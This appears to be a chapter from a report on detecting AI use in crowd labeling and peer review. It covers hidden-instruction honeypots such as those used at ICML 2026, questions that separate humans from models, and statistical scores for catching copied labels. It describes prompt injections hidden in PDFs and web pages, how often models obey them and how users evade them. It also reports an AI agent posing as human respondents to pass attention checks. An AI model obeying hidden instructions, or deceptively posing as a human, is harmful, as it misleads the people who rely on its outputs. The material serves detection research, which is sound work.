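Honeypot items give the requester a more specific sign to look for than suspicious wording. One kind is a hidden instruction that tells any model reading the task material to leave a particular mark in its answer, such as an unusual phrase. The other is a discriminating question, which is visible to everyone but tends to get different answers from people and models.

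Evidence that a submission followed a well-designed hidden instruction is about the strongest sign of AI use that a finished text can contain, although many AI users never trigger one. An answer to a question designed to separate people from models only makes AI use more or less likely, and these questions can stop working when a new model comes out.

### Why the mark should be random

Suppose a requester hides an instruction to use the word "multifaceted". Some honest workers use that word anyway, so the requester would need to know how often people write it. Old answers are a poor guide because writing habits change, and the check would repeatedly flag a worker who likes the word.

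Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, avoid this problem by drawing the mark at random from a long list. They developed the method for scientific conferences, which send each paper to reviewers as a PDF. Some reviewers upload the PDF to a chatbot and have it write the review. One type of mark is an invented citation at the start of the review, such as "Following Baker et al. (2016)". The researchers combined 9,999 common American surnames with 11 years, for a total of 109,989 possible citations.

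A review can open with only one citation, and the organizers draw theirs without regard to what the reviewer will write. An honest review therefore has at most a 1 in 109,989 chance of opening with the one they drew, even if the reviewer begins every review with a citation from the list.

If the mark can appear anywhere in the text, an honest review may contain several marks from the list. A review that contains m of the W marks has an m/W chance of containing the one the organizers drew. The test therefore ignores any review with more than k marks from the list, which keeps the false positive rate at or below k/W. For example, one list has 1,000 rare technical terms. Reviews written for a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT, contained 4.6 of these terms on average, so about 0.46% of the reviews should match a randomly drawn term, and the researchers found that 0.4% did.

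That rate would still mean about 40 false accusations among the 10,022 reviews from that conference. Rao and colleagues therefore limit the chance of making even one false accusation in the whole batch, called the family-wise error rate. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. If organizers accept a 5% risk across 10,000 reviews, each review gets a risk of 1 in 200,000. Even the list of 109,989 citations is too short to meet that standard, so the test would never flag anyone.

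The researchers instead count how many candidate marks the reviews contain. The chance of at least one false flag is at most that total divided by the length of the list. The 2021 reviews contained about 320 of the listed citations, so the chance was at most 320/109,989, or 0.3%. Most reviews contain no listed citation and add nothing to this limit. If the total is too high, a program removes some reviews or marks from the test. The program must do this without using information about which marks the organizers drew, or the guarantee would no longer hold.

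Rao and colleagues tested this by mixing 100 marked AI reviews into the 10,022 older reviews. They also measured how often chatbots included the mark when the instruction was in white text at the end of the PDF, and whether the mark survived when another model paraphrased the review.

| Mark | Length of list | Chatbots left the mark | Mark survived paraphrasing | Marked reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
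| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% | 100% |
| Set opening words | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% | 6% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% | 0% |

In the last column, the chance of any false flag in the batch is at most 1%. The test made no false flags at that setting, here or among 28,028 reviews from 2024. The two short lists were nearly useless under this limit, even though chatbots usually followed the instructions. For the same reason, a labeling platform that checks thousands of answers at once would need a long list.

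These results come from outdated models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also depended heavily on how the researchers hid the text. When they used a font that people can't read, GPT-4o left the mark in at least 87% of reviews and Gemini 2.0 Flash in at most 3%. A requester would have to test each hidden instruction on the chatbots workers currently use.

### What happened at ICML 2026

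*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, used this method on their reviewers. The reviewers were researchers evaluating scientific papers, not paid annotators, and many reviewed because the conference required it of people who submitted papers.

The conference had two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organizers assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said that either was fine. For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a model to include both in its review.

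The organizers hid two phrases in each paper to make accidental matches rarer. If every honest review contained 50 of the dictionary's 170,000 phrases, a single hidden phrase per paper would give each review a 1 in 3,400 chance of matching. The conference received roughly 80,000 reviews, so about 24 honest ones would match. With two hidden phrases, a review must contain both to match. The dictionary has about 14.4 billion possible pairs, and a review with 50 phrases contains 1,225 of them, so its chance of matching is about 1 in 12 million. The chance of even one accidental match among 80,000 such reviews is then below 1%.

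The organizers found the hidden phrases in 795 Policy A reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. A person checked every one, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text. The organizers deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each paper had broken the rule. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews, and deleted everything those people had submitted.

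The organizers list several reasons why the method misses AI use:

- Reviewers could find the hidden text and remove it or work around it, and its existence was public for almost the whole review period.
- Reviewers could edit the phrases out of the finished review.
- A model could ignore the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time.

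They conclude that the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone uploads the PDF and pastes in the result.

A later anonymous survey of 1,486 ICML reviewers and other officials helps estimate how many rule breakers the hidden instructions missed (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Of the reviewers under the no-AI policy, 22.5% said they had used a model anyway. Based on stated preferences, an estimated 3,200 to 11,600 reviewers worked under that policy, so the 506 who were caught make up between 4% and 16% of them. If the survey rate applied to all of them, the hidden instructions caught between about 20% and 70% of the rule breakers.

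This comparison is rough because the survey was voluntary, and people the organizers had punished may have been less willing to answer. The survey also counted people who used a model only to understand a paper, which would leave no phrase in the review. But the real rate of AI use may have been higher than 22.5%. Pangram classified only 52.2% of the reviews under the no-AI policy as human-written, though reviewers may have used only grammar tools on some of the rest, which the policy tolerated in some cases.

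### How an honest person can leave the mark

The figure of 1 in many millions is only the chance of a coincidental match by an honest person who never saw the instruction, and some people do see it.

In 2026, NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who uploaded the papers to chatbots. According to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw some of the hidden text after converting a paper from PDF to Word to review it. Auer assumed the authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers and at first rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss it online. The organizers have told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalize the papers.

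Rilla and colleagues warn that a browser's reader mode, an extension or an accessibility tool can reveal text that the requester meant to hide on a web page. A changed color scheme can also reveal white text. A screen reader might read the hidden instruction aloud in the same voice as the rest of the task. A translation program might translate it along with everything else, so a worker who is allowed to use one would see a strange but apparently genuine request.

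If the worker writes "the task says to mention mango, is this an error?", anyone who reads the answer will recognize the mistake. The manual check at ICML suited this kind of case. But if the worker follows the instruction, the answer looks the same as one from a model. A requester would have to test the task with common accessibility tools beforehand and ask the worker what they saw.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden instructions on 211 people who took a survey in person, under supervision, and were known to be answering for themselves. Two other tests for AI use flagged three of them, and adding two hidden instructions raised the total to five. About one person in 100 therefore triggered a hidden instruction but neither of the other tests. The instructions asked for a particular unlikely answer,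 which someone could also give by chance, and didn't use a pair of phrases from a list of 170,000.

NeurIPS planted phrases that human reviewers could easily write, including "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". The AI researcher Sara Atito found the same hidden text in all four papers she had to review. If the organizers used the same phrases in every paper, the guarantee from drawing phrases at random doesn't apply, and the false positive rate depends on how often people write those words.

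A true match also doesn't show how much the model contributed, only that a model read the task material and that some of its output reached the answer. Agarwal and colleagues claim no more than this, and say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. This evidence is enough for a requester who bans AI entirely. A requester who allows polishing can't treat every match as a violation, because a worker might upload the whole task along with their own draft and ask only for better grammar. If the worker pastes in only the draft, the model never receives the hidden instruction, so this method is less likely than an AI-text classifier to flag someone who only wanted their English corrected.

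### Hidden instructions in labeling tasks

A PDF is a convenient place for a hidden instruction because people upload the whole file, but labelers more often work on a web page and copy only the parts they need. Rilla and colleagues recommend making hidden text impossible to select, to prevent accidental copying. This protects honest workers, but it also keeps the instruction from reaching a chatbot when a worker copies the question. The instruction would then mainly affect browser agents, which read the page's code, and many of those ignore it. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that five of nine agents followed one hidden instruction every time and ignored the rest, while the other four almost never followed any.

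If workers can select the hidden text, they may notice it in the chat window before sending the question. White text on a white page also doesn't show up in a screenshot. The method should therefore work best when the task comes as a long document, such as a report to summarize or a transcript to judge. Even then, two odd phrases would be much more noticeable in a 30-word justification than in a review of several hundred words.

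Random drawing can also work for ratings. Suppose a requester draws a number from one to seven and hides an instruction to give that rating. An honest worker, even a careless one, has a 1 in 7 chance of matching, however they rate. One match is weak evidence, but an honest worker would match on all five of five such items only once in 16,807 times. A model that follows each instruction 80% of the time would match on all five only about a third of the time. Flagging anyone who matches on at least four would catch that model 74% of the time and wrongly flag an honest worker about once in 540 times. This only works if the worker's model receives the hidden text in every item and the worker copies its ratings.

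Developers also have a reason to make hidden instructions stop working. Rao and colleagues point out that these instructions exploit what security researchers usually regard as a vulnerability, since criminals can use the same technique to take control of someone else's model. An update that blocks such attacks would also keep workers from being caught. People adapt to hidden instructions too. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay critical of ICML's approach, predicts that reviewers will check papers for hidden text next year before giving them to a chatbot.

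### Dinner guests and red balls

A question can separate people from models without hiding anything. In their student pilot, Xu and Malkin noticed that people with and without a model answered an open-ended attention check differently, so they included two such questions in their drone survey. One asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, and the other asked for the shape of a red ball.

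Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist as their dinner guest, compared with one of the 153 other participants. Six of the suspects named Alan Turing and five named Leonardo da Vinci. The other participants most often chose someone they knew, such as a relative who had died (39.9%, against 28.3% of suspects). Another 19.0% of them chose a performer, such as Taylor Swift, while one suspect did.

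For the red ball's shape, 80.4% of suspects answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 68.6% of the others said "round" or "circle". More than 41% of suspects used more than one word, for example by writing a full sentence, compared with 5.9% of the others.

An answer's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is among AI users than among honest workers. Multiplying the prior odds that someone used AI by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the answer. The last column of the table applies the ratios to a group in which 8% use AI, the share that Xu and Malkin suspected in their basic Prolific survey.

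| Answer | Suspects | Others | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 8% use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist as dinner guest | 34.8% | 0.7% | 53 | 82% |
| More than one word about the ball | 41.3% | 5.9% | 7 | 38% |
| "Sphere" or "spherical" | 80.4% | at most 31.4% | at least 2.6 | at least 18% |

The dinner question's 0.7% rate among the others comes from a single person, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, which would lower precision to 46%. The question also misses about two thirds of the suspects.

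There are other reasons to expect worse results in practice. Xu and Malkin sorted the dinner guests into 11 categories and looked for differences, which tends to exaggerate the largest one. Some differences may also come from the gap between Mechanical Turk and Prolific workers rather than from AI use. A few suspects probably answered these short questions themselves and used a model only for the longer ones.

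How often honest workers give the same answers as a model also depends on whom the requester hires. Some labeling projects recruit physicists, programmers and mathematicians to judge technical answers. These workers may well name Alan Turing when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, and a mathematician has good reason to call a ball a sphere. A requester would need to ask similar workers the same question under supervision before treating any answer as suspicious.

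Xu and Malkin recommend using such questions to identify responses that need a closer look, and acknowledge that the answers aren't always conclusive. They also suggest comparing workers' answers with samples from current chatbots. In their informal tests, ChatGPT often chose Leonardo da Vinci, Gemini chose Ada Lovelace and Grok chose Elon Musk, so a requester who tested only one model would miss the common answers from the others.

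### Why ordinary attention checks fail

Many requesters plant attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. A typical one tells the worker to select "disagree" on a particular line. A person clicking through the task will often miss this, but a model processes every word it receives and follows explicit instructions well. If a worker pastes the question into a chatbot, the check makes the AI-assisted answer look more careful than many honest ones.

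Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a program that used OpenAI's o4-mini to complete surveys while posing as people of various ages, incomes and education levels. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that the paper overstates the threat to survey research. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Even if they are right that few such programs are taking surveys, a person can get the same correct answers from a chatbot.

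Models can also pass comprehension questions. Xu and Malkin gave their question to ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, and all three answered correctly. The suspected AI users who got it wrong therefore probably answered it without AI. An attention check can still show that a worker is careless, but passing one is almost no evidence of whether they used AI.

Asking directly whether a respondent is a model doesn't help much either. One of Westwood's questions told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time, and seven of nine other models also answered as humans. Westwood had instructed them to play a human character, and most workers using a chatbot wouldn't bother to do that. But those workers can read the question and would know to type 17 whatever the chatbot said.

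Another approach, called a reverse shibboleth, is to ask for something that a model can do and most people can't. Westwood's program named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which is suspiciously good for an ordinary person. But its score depended on the persona it was given, ranging from 30.0% for someone who hadn't finished high school to 95.5% for someone with a postgraduate degree. In a labeling project that hires experts, unusual knowledge is even weaker evidence of AI use, because it may be why the requester hired them.

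In an in-person survey by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, some of the 12 AI tests flagged more than 16% of the human participants. A requester who used one of those tests online without knowing this would mistake ordinary human errors for widespread AI use, so any of these questions needs testing on people first.

### Items built on models' mistakes

A requester can also look for tasks that people find easy and models get wrong. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, altered famous optical illusions so that nothing deceptive remained. In one of the original illusions, two circles of equal size appear unequal because of what surrounds them. Ullman showed models circles that really were different sizes, lines that really were crooked, and drawings of ordinary ducks. Many models treated these images as illusions, presumably because the images resembled examples in the training data.

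Rilla and colleagues found the same mistake when they made one circle smaller and models still described the two as equal. They give a similar example with text, based on a standard psychology puzzle about what someone will expect to find in a container they can't see into. When the container was transparent, so that the person could see inside, three models still gave the answer for an opaque one.

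A requester could build similar honeypots for labeling tasks by running a few hundred comparisons through current chatbots, keeping those on which the chatbots agree on the wrong reply, and having supervised workers confirm that people usually get them right. These items would look just like the rest of the job, so workers who use AI would have no particular reason to answer them without it.

Suppose chatbots choose the wrong reply on a honeypot item 80% of the time and honest workers do so 10% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 workers copy a chatbot's answer, the item flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 honest workers, so its precision, the share of flagged workers who copied a chatbot, is 47%. Honest workers make the mistake because they are tired, misunderstand the instructions or sincerely disagree with the requester. Adding more items helps only to a limited extent, because someone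 who misunderstands the instructions is likely to fail several. Rilla and colleagues therefore recommend treating such items as "probabilistic filters" and not as grounds for automatic exclusion.

The chatbots' error rate on an item also changes whenever a new model comes out. If an update reduces it to 20%, the item flags only 20 AI users but still flags 90 honest workers, and precision falls to 18%. If the chatbots stop making the mistake and the requester keeps using the item, every worker it flags will be honest.

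Rilla and colleagues noted in 2025 that models could already solve a set of tests that other researchers had proposed the year before. Visual items have had mixed results. In early 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues showed browser agents a drawing of a duck in the style of the duck-rabbit illusion, and the agents' failure rates ranged from 0 to 43%. Some of the agents couldn't process images, so their wrong answers were guesses. Among the four that could, failure rates ranged from 0 to 25%.

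By late 2026, at least some models could answer questions much like those about the altered circles. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) reports tests of two models from one developer. The models answered correctly when the drawings contained a real 10% difference, or when the question was about the physical facts. But for illusions of motion or of surfaces that aren't there, they still gave the illusion answer to control images that don't fool people. A requester could build an item on that weakness, but would have to check it against each new model.

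Honeypot items can also become less effective once they are published. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that knowing the specific tests made evasion much easier, and they advise researchers to vary their tests and keep developing new ones. This is a particular problem for labeling platforms, where workers see the same kinds of items every day and can discuss them.

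## Can AI use be detected when the submission is only a label?

Honeypot items cover only a few of the questions a labeler answers. The rest are ordinary choices and ratings, which contain no prose to run through an AI-text classifier. Even the survey detector by Wang and colleagues, which looks for patterns across a person's answers, needs several free-text answers from each person. A requester who has only labels can still use statistics to look for workers whose labels add no information beyond a model's, or who share a model's biases. In simulations, these statistics identify many of the workers who copy a model on every item. However, honest workers whose judgments resemble a model's also score poorly, and the newest models resemble people more closely than the ones in most of these tests.

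### Why plain agreement fails

Requesters often give the same item to several workers and check how often each worker agrees with the others. This catches people who click at random, but it can miss people who copy a chatbot, because two workers who copy the same model may agree more often than two careful workers do.

Take a task with two options, A and B, and consider only the items that a model labels A. Suppose honest workers each choose A on 70% of these items and agree with each other on 80% of them. Workers who copy the model choose A on only 95%, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice, and their Bs fall at random. Two copiers then agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the items, while a copier and an honest worker agree on only 68%.

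If copiers are rare, most of their peers are honest, so their average agreement is close to 68% and they look like poor workers. But once more than about 35% of the workers copy, the copiers have a higher average than the honest workers. A requester who dismisses the workers with the lowest agreement will then dismiss honest ones.

Annotators who copy labels from different models can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of chatbot answers with a reference choice for each pair. Each model matched the reference on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' formula, their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. On a second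 dataset, about the safety of answers, the models matched the reference 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in older models, with more accurate models sharing more of their errors.

Paying workers for agreement doesn't solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when payment depends only on accuracy or agreement, the amount needed to keep workers making an effort grows without limit as their AI assistant improves. The paper suggests paying bonuses on planted items that the assistant gets wrong.

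### Subtracting what a model explains

Zhang and colleagues propose a score that ignores any agreement between workers that the model's labels can explain. It extends peer prediction, a family of methods for scoring workers by how well their answers predict other people's, so the requester doesn't need to know which answers are right.

The requester first has a model label the items and groups them by its answer. Within the group labeled A, the requester picks an item and checks whether two workers gave it the same label. The requester then compares the first worker's label on that item with the second worker's label on a different item from the same group. Agreement across different items shows how often the two would match if their labels had nothing in common beyond the model's answer. The score is the difference between the two rates, averaged over the groups:

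score = Σₖ P(model says k) × [agreement on the same item − agreement across different items, where the model says k]

For the items labeled A in the example above, the calculation gives:

| Pair of workers | Agree on the same item | Agree across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| Two copiers | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 |
| One honest worker and one copier | 68% | 68% | 0 |

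The 58% for honest workers is 0.7² + 0.3², the agreement expected if they chose independently. Their actual agreement is higher because they tend to choose B on the same items, so they must be responding to something in those items that the model's label doesn't reflect. The copiers agree more often than honest workers do, but they would agree just as often on unrelated items.

The score also detects the lazier strategy of giving every comment the same label. If only 5% of comments are toxic, someone who marks every comment "not toxic" agrees with accurate workers 95% of the time. But their labels match those workers' labels for different comments just as often, so they score 0.

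A worker who copies on a random half of the items and works honestly on the rest scores 0.11 against honest peers, half the full score. Honest workers' scores fall as copying spreads, because they score 0 whenever their peer is a copier. If 30% of the peers copy, an honest worker averages about 0.15, still well above the copiers' 0. Plain agreement would barely distinguish the two groups at that point.

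When annotators have more than two options, Zhang and colleagues count two labels as agreeing if they occur together on an item more often than chance predicts. "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" can therefore count as agreement. The method doesn't need examples of known AI use.

### What has to be true for copiers to score zero

Copiers score 0 in the example because their departures from the requester's model are random. Zhang and colleagues split this assumption into two parts. Given a model's label that the requester already has, a copied label must add almost no information about the right answer, and two copied labels must be almost independent of each other. If both parts hold, no way of using a model can score more than slightly higher than honest work.

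In a test of this, five models labeled every item three times. Neither part held, even when all the labels came from the same model. A likely reason is that a model is less consistent on some items than on others. Suppose it always answers A on 90% of the items in the group and half the time on the other 10%. A copier still chooses A on 95% of items overall, but two copiers' Bs now fall within the same 10% of items, so the copiers agree on 95% of items instead of 90.5% and score 0.045.

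A weaker assumption is enough if workers on each item either judge honestly or submit something that doesn't depend on their own judgment. The assumption is that, after the requester accounts for the model's labels, two honest workers' labels have more in common than two copiers' labels do, and more than a copier's and an honest worker's do. It held in almost every test where the requester and the copiers used the same model. On the researchers' measure, where 0 means nothing in common, two people's hate speech labels scored 0.17 and two GPT-4 copiers' labels scored 0.03.

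The exception was GPT-4 on preferences between chatbot answers, where two GPT-4 copiers had 0.26 in common, compared with 0.23 for two people. This exception is worrying because GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models and many labeling projects exist to collect preferences.

The method also treats human judgment as the standard. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people at a task, any remaining agreement among people that the model's labels don't explain may come from shared mistakes, which the score would then reward.

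### Tests with simulated copiers

The researchers lacked ground truth, so they replaced some of the workers in existing datasets with simulated cheaters. One dataset had 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment and an average of 73 comments per worker. The other had 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, with four labelers per comparison and an average of about 180 comparisons per labeler.

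The simulation turned up to 20% of the workers into copiers, who submitted a model's label for every item. Other simulated cheaters chose labels at random or gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows how well each method separated both kinds of cheater from the original workers when the copiers used GPT-4. The last column gives the AUC that each method fell below in a tenth of the trials.

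| Method | AUC, toxicity | AUC, preferences | Preferences, worst tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement on labels that differ from the model's | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Estimated error rates | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Zhang and colleagues' score | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The "estimated error rates" method is expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating each item's correct label and how often each worker is wrong. On preference labels, every method except the new score sometimes did worse than guessing, ranking honest workers as more suspicious than cheaters. On toxicity labels, the new score was only slightly better than agreement minus chance.

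The 0.85 is surprisingly high for the one case in which even the weaker assumption failed. This may be because at most 20% of workers copied, so most of a copier's peers were honest and the extra agreement between copiers hardly affected the scores. The method would presumably do worse on a platform where most workers copied the same strong model.

The AUC also covers the random and lazy cheaters, so it doesn't measure how well the score finds AI use in particular. The new score's large advantage on preferences appeared only with GPT-4. When copiers used GPT-3.5 or one of three small open models, expectation-maximization reached 0.92 to 0.97, while the new score reached 0.91 to 0.93. Those models' preferences probably differed enough from people's that the copiers looked like ordinary bad workers. All five models are now obsolete, but GPT-4 is the best guide to what would happen with a current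 chatbot.

The requester can run a model on only some of the items. With 15% of workers copying, model labels for half of the items were enough to beat agreement minus chance in nearly every dataset, and sometimes 20% was enough.

### Honest workers who score low and copiers who don't

Human workers scored higher on average than each type of cheater, but some scored below the cheaters' average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these workers may have been cheating and that others may have received unusually hard items.

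An honest worker can also score low by chance. With one comparison of each kind per item, an honest worker's score in the earlier example would have a standard error of about 0.14 after 20 items, and about 6% of honest workers would score below 0, the copiers' average. After 73 items, the standard error would fall to about 0.07 and the share scoring below 0 to about 0.2%. New workers are therefore much more likely to be falsely flagged than established ones.

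Copiers can score well if the requester subtracts the wrong model's labels. When the copied model and the requester's model differed in the tests, the copied labels often still had much more in common with human labels than random answers did. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score with each of several models' labels and keeping the lowest result, since a copier should score low with the labels of the model they used. This worked in a simulation where copiers chose between two models and the requester had labels from both. It protects less against a model the requester hasn't tried, and every added model gives an honest worker another chance of a low score.

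Zhang and colleagues worry less about workers who all use different models, because older methods can catch them as outliers. But in newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, about the same as between three of Google's Gemini models. People who copy different frontier models may therefore still agree with each other too often to look like outliers.

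That similarity should also help a requester who uses a frontier model from another company. A small free model would probably be a poor substitute, since the errors of frontier models and small open ones correlated at only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues compared the models' errors but didn't test any method of catching copiers, so nobody yet knows how much a mismatch matters with 2026 models.

Workers who blend their own view with a model's are a more basic problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that if copied labels still have anything in common after the subtraction, blending scores higher than honest work in some situations. They consider such strategies complex and impractical. Some are, but a worker can also blend simply by reading an item, looking at the chatbot's answer and accepting it when unsure.

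In the earlier example, suppose an honest worker switches a third of their Bs to A because a model labeled them A. If the switched items are a random third, the worker's score against an honest peer falls from 0.22 to 0.15. But if they are exactly the doubtful items on which the peer had chosen A, the score rises to 0.28, so the worker looks better than someone who didn't use AI.

The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests that people readily accept a model's advice. Crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions moved their labels toward those suggestions and reported more confidence in their work. A requester who wants unaided judgment would want to detect this influence, but the score is little help in doing so.

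### How J-Detector uses models' biases

*Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) looks for biases that language models bring to their judgments. Models tend to favor superficial qualities in the texts they judge, such as length, complexity and a confident tone. If a worker's ratings follow these qualities the way a model's do, that is some evidence that a model produced them.

Their program, J-Detector, needs the ratings and the texts that the worker rated, but no written explanation. It combines three kinds of information about each judgment:

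- the rating itself, or several ratings if the worker scored several qualities;
- measurements of the rated text, including its length, vocabulary, sentence structure and use of words such as "possibly";
- scores that a small language model, Qwen3-8B, gives the text for style, wording, format and the qualities the worker had to rate.

When a judgment compares two answers, the program also uses the differences between them, such as how much longer one is. The researchers trained standard classifiers, including random forests, on judgments known to come from people or from models. To assess a set of judgments, the program adds up the classifier's scores.

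Asking a language model to act as the detector worked no better than guessing. A text classifier trained only on the ratings did well when each judgment contained several ratings, but its F1 score was 51% on sets of four judgments from HelpSteer3, a collection of chatbot comparisons that each have a single preference grade. J-Detector scored 68 to 74% on the same sets, depending on the type of classifier it used.

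Its performance depended heavily on how much information the labels contained:

| What the researchers varied | F1 score in the easier case | F1 score in the harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments (HelpSteer3) | 85.0% with sixteen | 63.9% with one |
| Rating scale (HelpSteer3) | 72.9% with seven points | 57.7% with three points |
| Ratings per item (conference reviews) | 97.2% with five | 72.3% with one |
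| Models that produced the judgments (HelpSteer2) | 99.8% with one | 66.9% with several mixed together |

HelpSteer2 is an older dataset in which people rated single answers on five qualities. The near-perfect result on it is weak evidence that AI use can be detected in a task that collects only one preference per item.

With one comparison, J-Detector's F1 score is 63.9%, lower than the 67% that flagging everything would get if half of the test cases came from models. With sixteen comparisons, the score is 85%, which is much more useful but still a weak basis for accusing anyone. If copiers and honest workers were equal in number and the errors were evenly split, an F1 score of 85% would mean catching 85% of copiers and wrongly flagging 15% of honest workers. At those rates, among 1,000 workers of whom 100 copy, J-Detector would flag 85 copiers and 135 honest people.

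A labeler who works for a week produces far more than sixteen judgments, so the obvious remedy is to add more. Li and colleagues describe how much this should help with a formula:

detectability = 1 − exp(−β × m × d × log S × Δ²)

Here m is the number of judgments, d is the number of ratings in each, S is the number of points on the scale, and β is a constant that depends on the data and the model. Δ is the gap between the distributions of human and model judgments, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Because the formula squares Δ, halving the gap means four times as many labels are needed for the same detectability. The formula also treats every rating as independent evidence, which is optimistic because someone who finds an answer correct will usually find it helpful too.

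AI labels seem to be getting harder to tell from human ones. Among the 20 models Li and colleagues tested, those with higher scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, were harder to detect. Larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, and commercial models were generally harder to detect than open ones. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5-mini, date from 2025. Workers are likely to use recent commercial chatbots, so J-Detector would probably do worse on their submissions than its average results suggest.

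The drop when researchers mixed several models' judgments is a problem for the same reason. They mixed up to ten models in both the training and test data, so the classifier had seen examples from every model it had to recognize. A labeling platform would also have to detect labels from models released after the classifier was trained.

Training the detector requires human judgments that the requester can trust, along with model judgments on the same kind of task. J-Detector scored 64.4% when it had only 60 training examples from conference reviews. Its task was always to decide whether a whole set of judgments came from a person or a model, and someone who copies a third of their labels from a model and makes the rest honestly fits neither category.

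### What happens to an honest worker who agrees with models

An honest worker can agree with a model because their preferences are similar to the model's, or because both are right. Zhang and colleagues' score can't distinguish this worker from one who copies the model. In the earlier example, honest peers choose A on 70% of the items that the model labels A. Someone who honestly chooses A on 90% of those items can score at most 0.14, even if a peer also chooses B every time they do. At 95% the maximum is 0.07, and at 100% it is 0, however carefully they work.

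The score is technically right about such a worker, since their labels contain nothing the requester couldn't have got from the model. It may therefore help a requester decide which labels are worth paying for, but it is much weaker evidence that the worker used AI.

This matters more because such workers are now normal on some tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labeled 100 texts per study without discussing them, and 13 models worked from the same instructions. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed with each other most, their agreement averaged 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement between the researchers and each model except the oldest was between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers'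 agreement with each other averaged 0.28, and those models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reports a similar result for a different labeling task. The best of six models matched human labels 79.9% of the time, and people matched one another 79.2% of the time.

Models also had trouble with the same texts as people. In the political science tasks with higher agreement, the models' average agreement with one coder fell from about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed to 0.66 on texts where they didn't. A requester therefore can't rely on difficult items to tell people from models. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, whose labels matched the coders' labels less closely than the models' did. In such a task, workers who copied a recent model's labels would score better than typical honest workers when checked against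 careful human labels.

Suppose a task has two equally common answers, and people and the requester's model are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. If any two of them agree on a share *a* of the items, honest workers get an average of (2a − 1)(1 − a) on Zhang and colleagues' score.

| Agreement between any two judges, human or model | Honest workers' average score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 |
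| 80% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.045 |

The score can't rise above 0.125 under these conditions, compared with 0.22 in the earlier example, where people agreed with each other more than with the model. If honest workers averaged 0.12, about 5% of those with 73 labels each would score below 0 by chance, instead of the earlier 0.2%. If 100 of 1,000 workers copied the requester's model and averaged 0, a cutoff at 0 would flag about 50 of them along with 43 honest workers. Anyone who copied a different model of equal quality would score as well as an honest worker if that model's mistakes were independent of those of the requester's model. Frontier models share some errors, which would help the requester by pulling such a copier's score toward 0.

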